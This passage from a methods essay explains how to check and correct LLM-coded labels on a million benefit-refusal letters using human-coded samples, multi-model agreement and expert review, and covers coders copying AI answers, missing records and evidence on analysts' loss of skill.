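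The same mathematics applies to documents, with the share of the more common answer replacing the model's score. People put 76% of the letters in the more common category and the model agreed with them on 89%, so the factor-of-two limit does not apply. Here ρ² is about 0.54, which allows a gain of 2.2. The weighted estimate from *PPI++* achieves that gain, since its standard error matches that of an estimate from about 1,100 human codes.

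For rare events, however, the limit is hard to escape. If 1% of letters contain a threat, a model can save more than half the human work only if it is wrong on fewer than 1% of all letters. A program can also agree with people on most letters without saving any human work. For example, if people mark 5% of the letters and a program marks 5% at random, the two agree 90.5% of the time.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 as a rule of thumb. At that level, the machine's labels make the human sample as informative as one about 1.5 times as large. This rule is more useful than an accuracy target because ρ² accounts for how rare the category is.

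The proof assumes that people code a plain random sample, but choosing the records more carefully can reduce the human coding needed even further. If coders read 250 of the letters the model marked and 250 of the others, and the researcher weights each group by its share of the million, the standard error falls to about 1.14 points. Without the model, a plain random sample would need about 1,400 human-coded letters to match that. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses the model's stated confidence to decide which texts people should code. The model can be wrong even when its stated confidence is high, so people must still read some of those texts.

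### Replacing the human codes with more models

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, propose using three or more models instead of human codes. In the simplest version, three models err independently and equally often in both directions. If each is right 90% of the time, any two agree on 82% of documents. A researcher who sees 82% agreement in every pair can therefore infer that each model is 90% accurate.

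Shared errors make this calculation overestimate accuracy. Suppose each model is still right 90% of the time, but half of its errors are on documents that all three get wrong. Each pair then agrees about 90.5% of the time, and the same calculation implies 95% accuracy, or half the true error rate.

Egami and Shin relax the assumption that models' errors are independent, allowing models to share errors if the cause is something the researcher can measure, such as a text's length or difficulty. With more than three models, the researcher can also test whether the pattern of agreement fits the relaxed assumption. But if every model misreads a phrase in the same way, and nothing the researcher has measured explains the error, the labels look exactly as they would if the models were right. Egami and Shin present their method as a complement to human codes and show how to combine the two. The method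 is most useful where human coding is very expensive, but as an independent check on AI, it assumes much of what such a check should test.

### When coders use AI themselves

A human-coded sample loses its value if the coders ask a model for the answers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models when asked to summarize research abstracts. The rate for tick-box coding may be much lower.

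Even if the coders copied the same model's answers for only a random 30% of the benefit letters, the measured bias would shrink from 7 points to 4.9, and the corrected estimate would be 25.1% instead of 23%. This less accurate estimate would also look more precise, because copied answers never differ from the model's and so would lower the standard error from 1.45 to about 1.2 points.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found that asking workers not to use models and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use only by about half, from around 30%. The AI-produced answers were unusually alike but of high quality, so a quality check would not expose them. Since 500 letters take only 17 hours to code, a researcher can have people code them in a supervised room without internet access. She can also include letters that the model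 is known to misread. A coder who repeats the model's mistakes on those letters has probably been copying from it.

### When the model is better than the coders

The correction treats the human code as the truth. This was a reasonable default when machine labels were crude, but *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) cites studies in which GPT-4 matched or beat paid online workers at coding text. Suppose tired coders had mistaken a department's name for a person's in the 45 letters where only the model found nobody named. The model would have been right about those letters, and the correction would have made its estimate worse.

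*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) deals with this by adding a third level of checking. The model labels everything, two people code a random sample, and an expert decides some of the cases in that sample. The expert's decisions are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. In simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone, as long as the coders' labels carried useful information.

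In the example, an expert could read all 55 letters on which the model and the coders disagreed, plus 45 chosen at random from the 445 on which they agreed. Each of those 45 would count about ten times, since it represents about ten letters. The expert needs to read some of the letters they agreed on because the coders and the model can make the same mistake. She should not know which answer came from the model, because her opinion of AI could influence her decisions.

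Expert review shows only what an expert would conclude from the text. Even an expert would have attributed the humanities grant cancellations to the acting chair whose name was on the letters. To find out who really made a decision, someone has to trace a few of the sampled documents back to the people involved.

### Missing records and missing categories

The researcher can sample only from the million letters. If agencies refused another 500,000 people by telephone and 60% of them had nobody to appeal to, the true share would be about 35%, not 23%. As with the large vaccination surveys, a bigger sample would not correct this error. Egami and colleagues exclude some such cases from their guarantee, which does not cover documents that are unavailable at the time of coding.

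To fix this, she needs evidence from outside the archive. She could compare the number of letters with the number of applications an agency received minus the number it approved. If the totals don't match, interviewers could ask a random sample of applicants how they learned of the decision. Desmond's survey similarly found evictions that had never reached a court.

Missing categories are a different problem, because the letters may contain the evidence. Coders who are asked only whether a letter names an official will not report that many letters now tell people to take their complaint to a chatbot. Some coders should read without a list of categories and write down whatever seems new. If a pattern appears in one letter in a hundred, a random sample of 500 will almost certainly include it. If it appears in one in a thousand, the chance is only 39%, and raising it to 95% requires about 3,000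 letters, or 100 hours of reading. Someone also has to recognize that the pattern matters, which is easier for a person who has spent time in the offices that send the letters.

### Whether analysts keep the skill

These checks depend on people who can still judge a document well without a model. Most measurements of whether people lose such skills come from other kinds of work, especially medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies (bowel examinations). After their centers introduced AI that points out possible growths, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4%.

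The study compared three months before the change with three months after, without randomization. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the further objections that the two groups of patients differed and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and in 27.2% after it was removed, but the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%. The trial therefore does not rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland. The AI also had not raised the experienced doctors'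 detection rate, so they may never have come to depend on it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, also describes the evidence as reassuring.

Short experiments with learners also had mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers randomly gave some of 354 people an AI assistant for fraction problems, and those people later did worse without it and gave up sooner. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles also did worse once it was removed, although weaker solvers may have asked for more help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no significant harm from access to AI in a randomized experiment. Fewer than 40% of participants with the ordinary assistant ever asked it for a complete answer. Feedback encouraging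 people to reflect on their own thinking improved their later scores.

The closest case to an analyst's work comes from accounting. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) studied a firm that stopped using software for managing records of fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the accountants could not do the task without it, and this caused serious problems for clients. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) argues that workers and managers may both fail to notice the loss of skill. The case covers one firm, and nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived, but it shows why an office should not wait for a failure to find out what its staff can do.

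An office can test its analysts every year on documents that experts coded before the model came into use. It can also have them code the random sample before they see the machine's labels, which both checks the model and gives them practice. But if five analysts share 500 letters, each spends little more than three hours a year coding. To keep its staff competent, an office may have to give them more letters than it needs to check the model.
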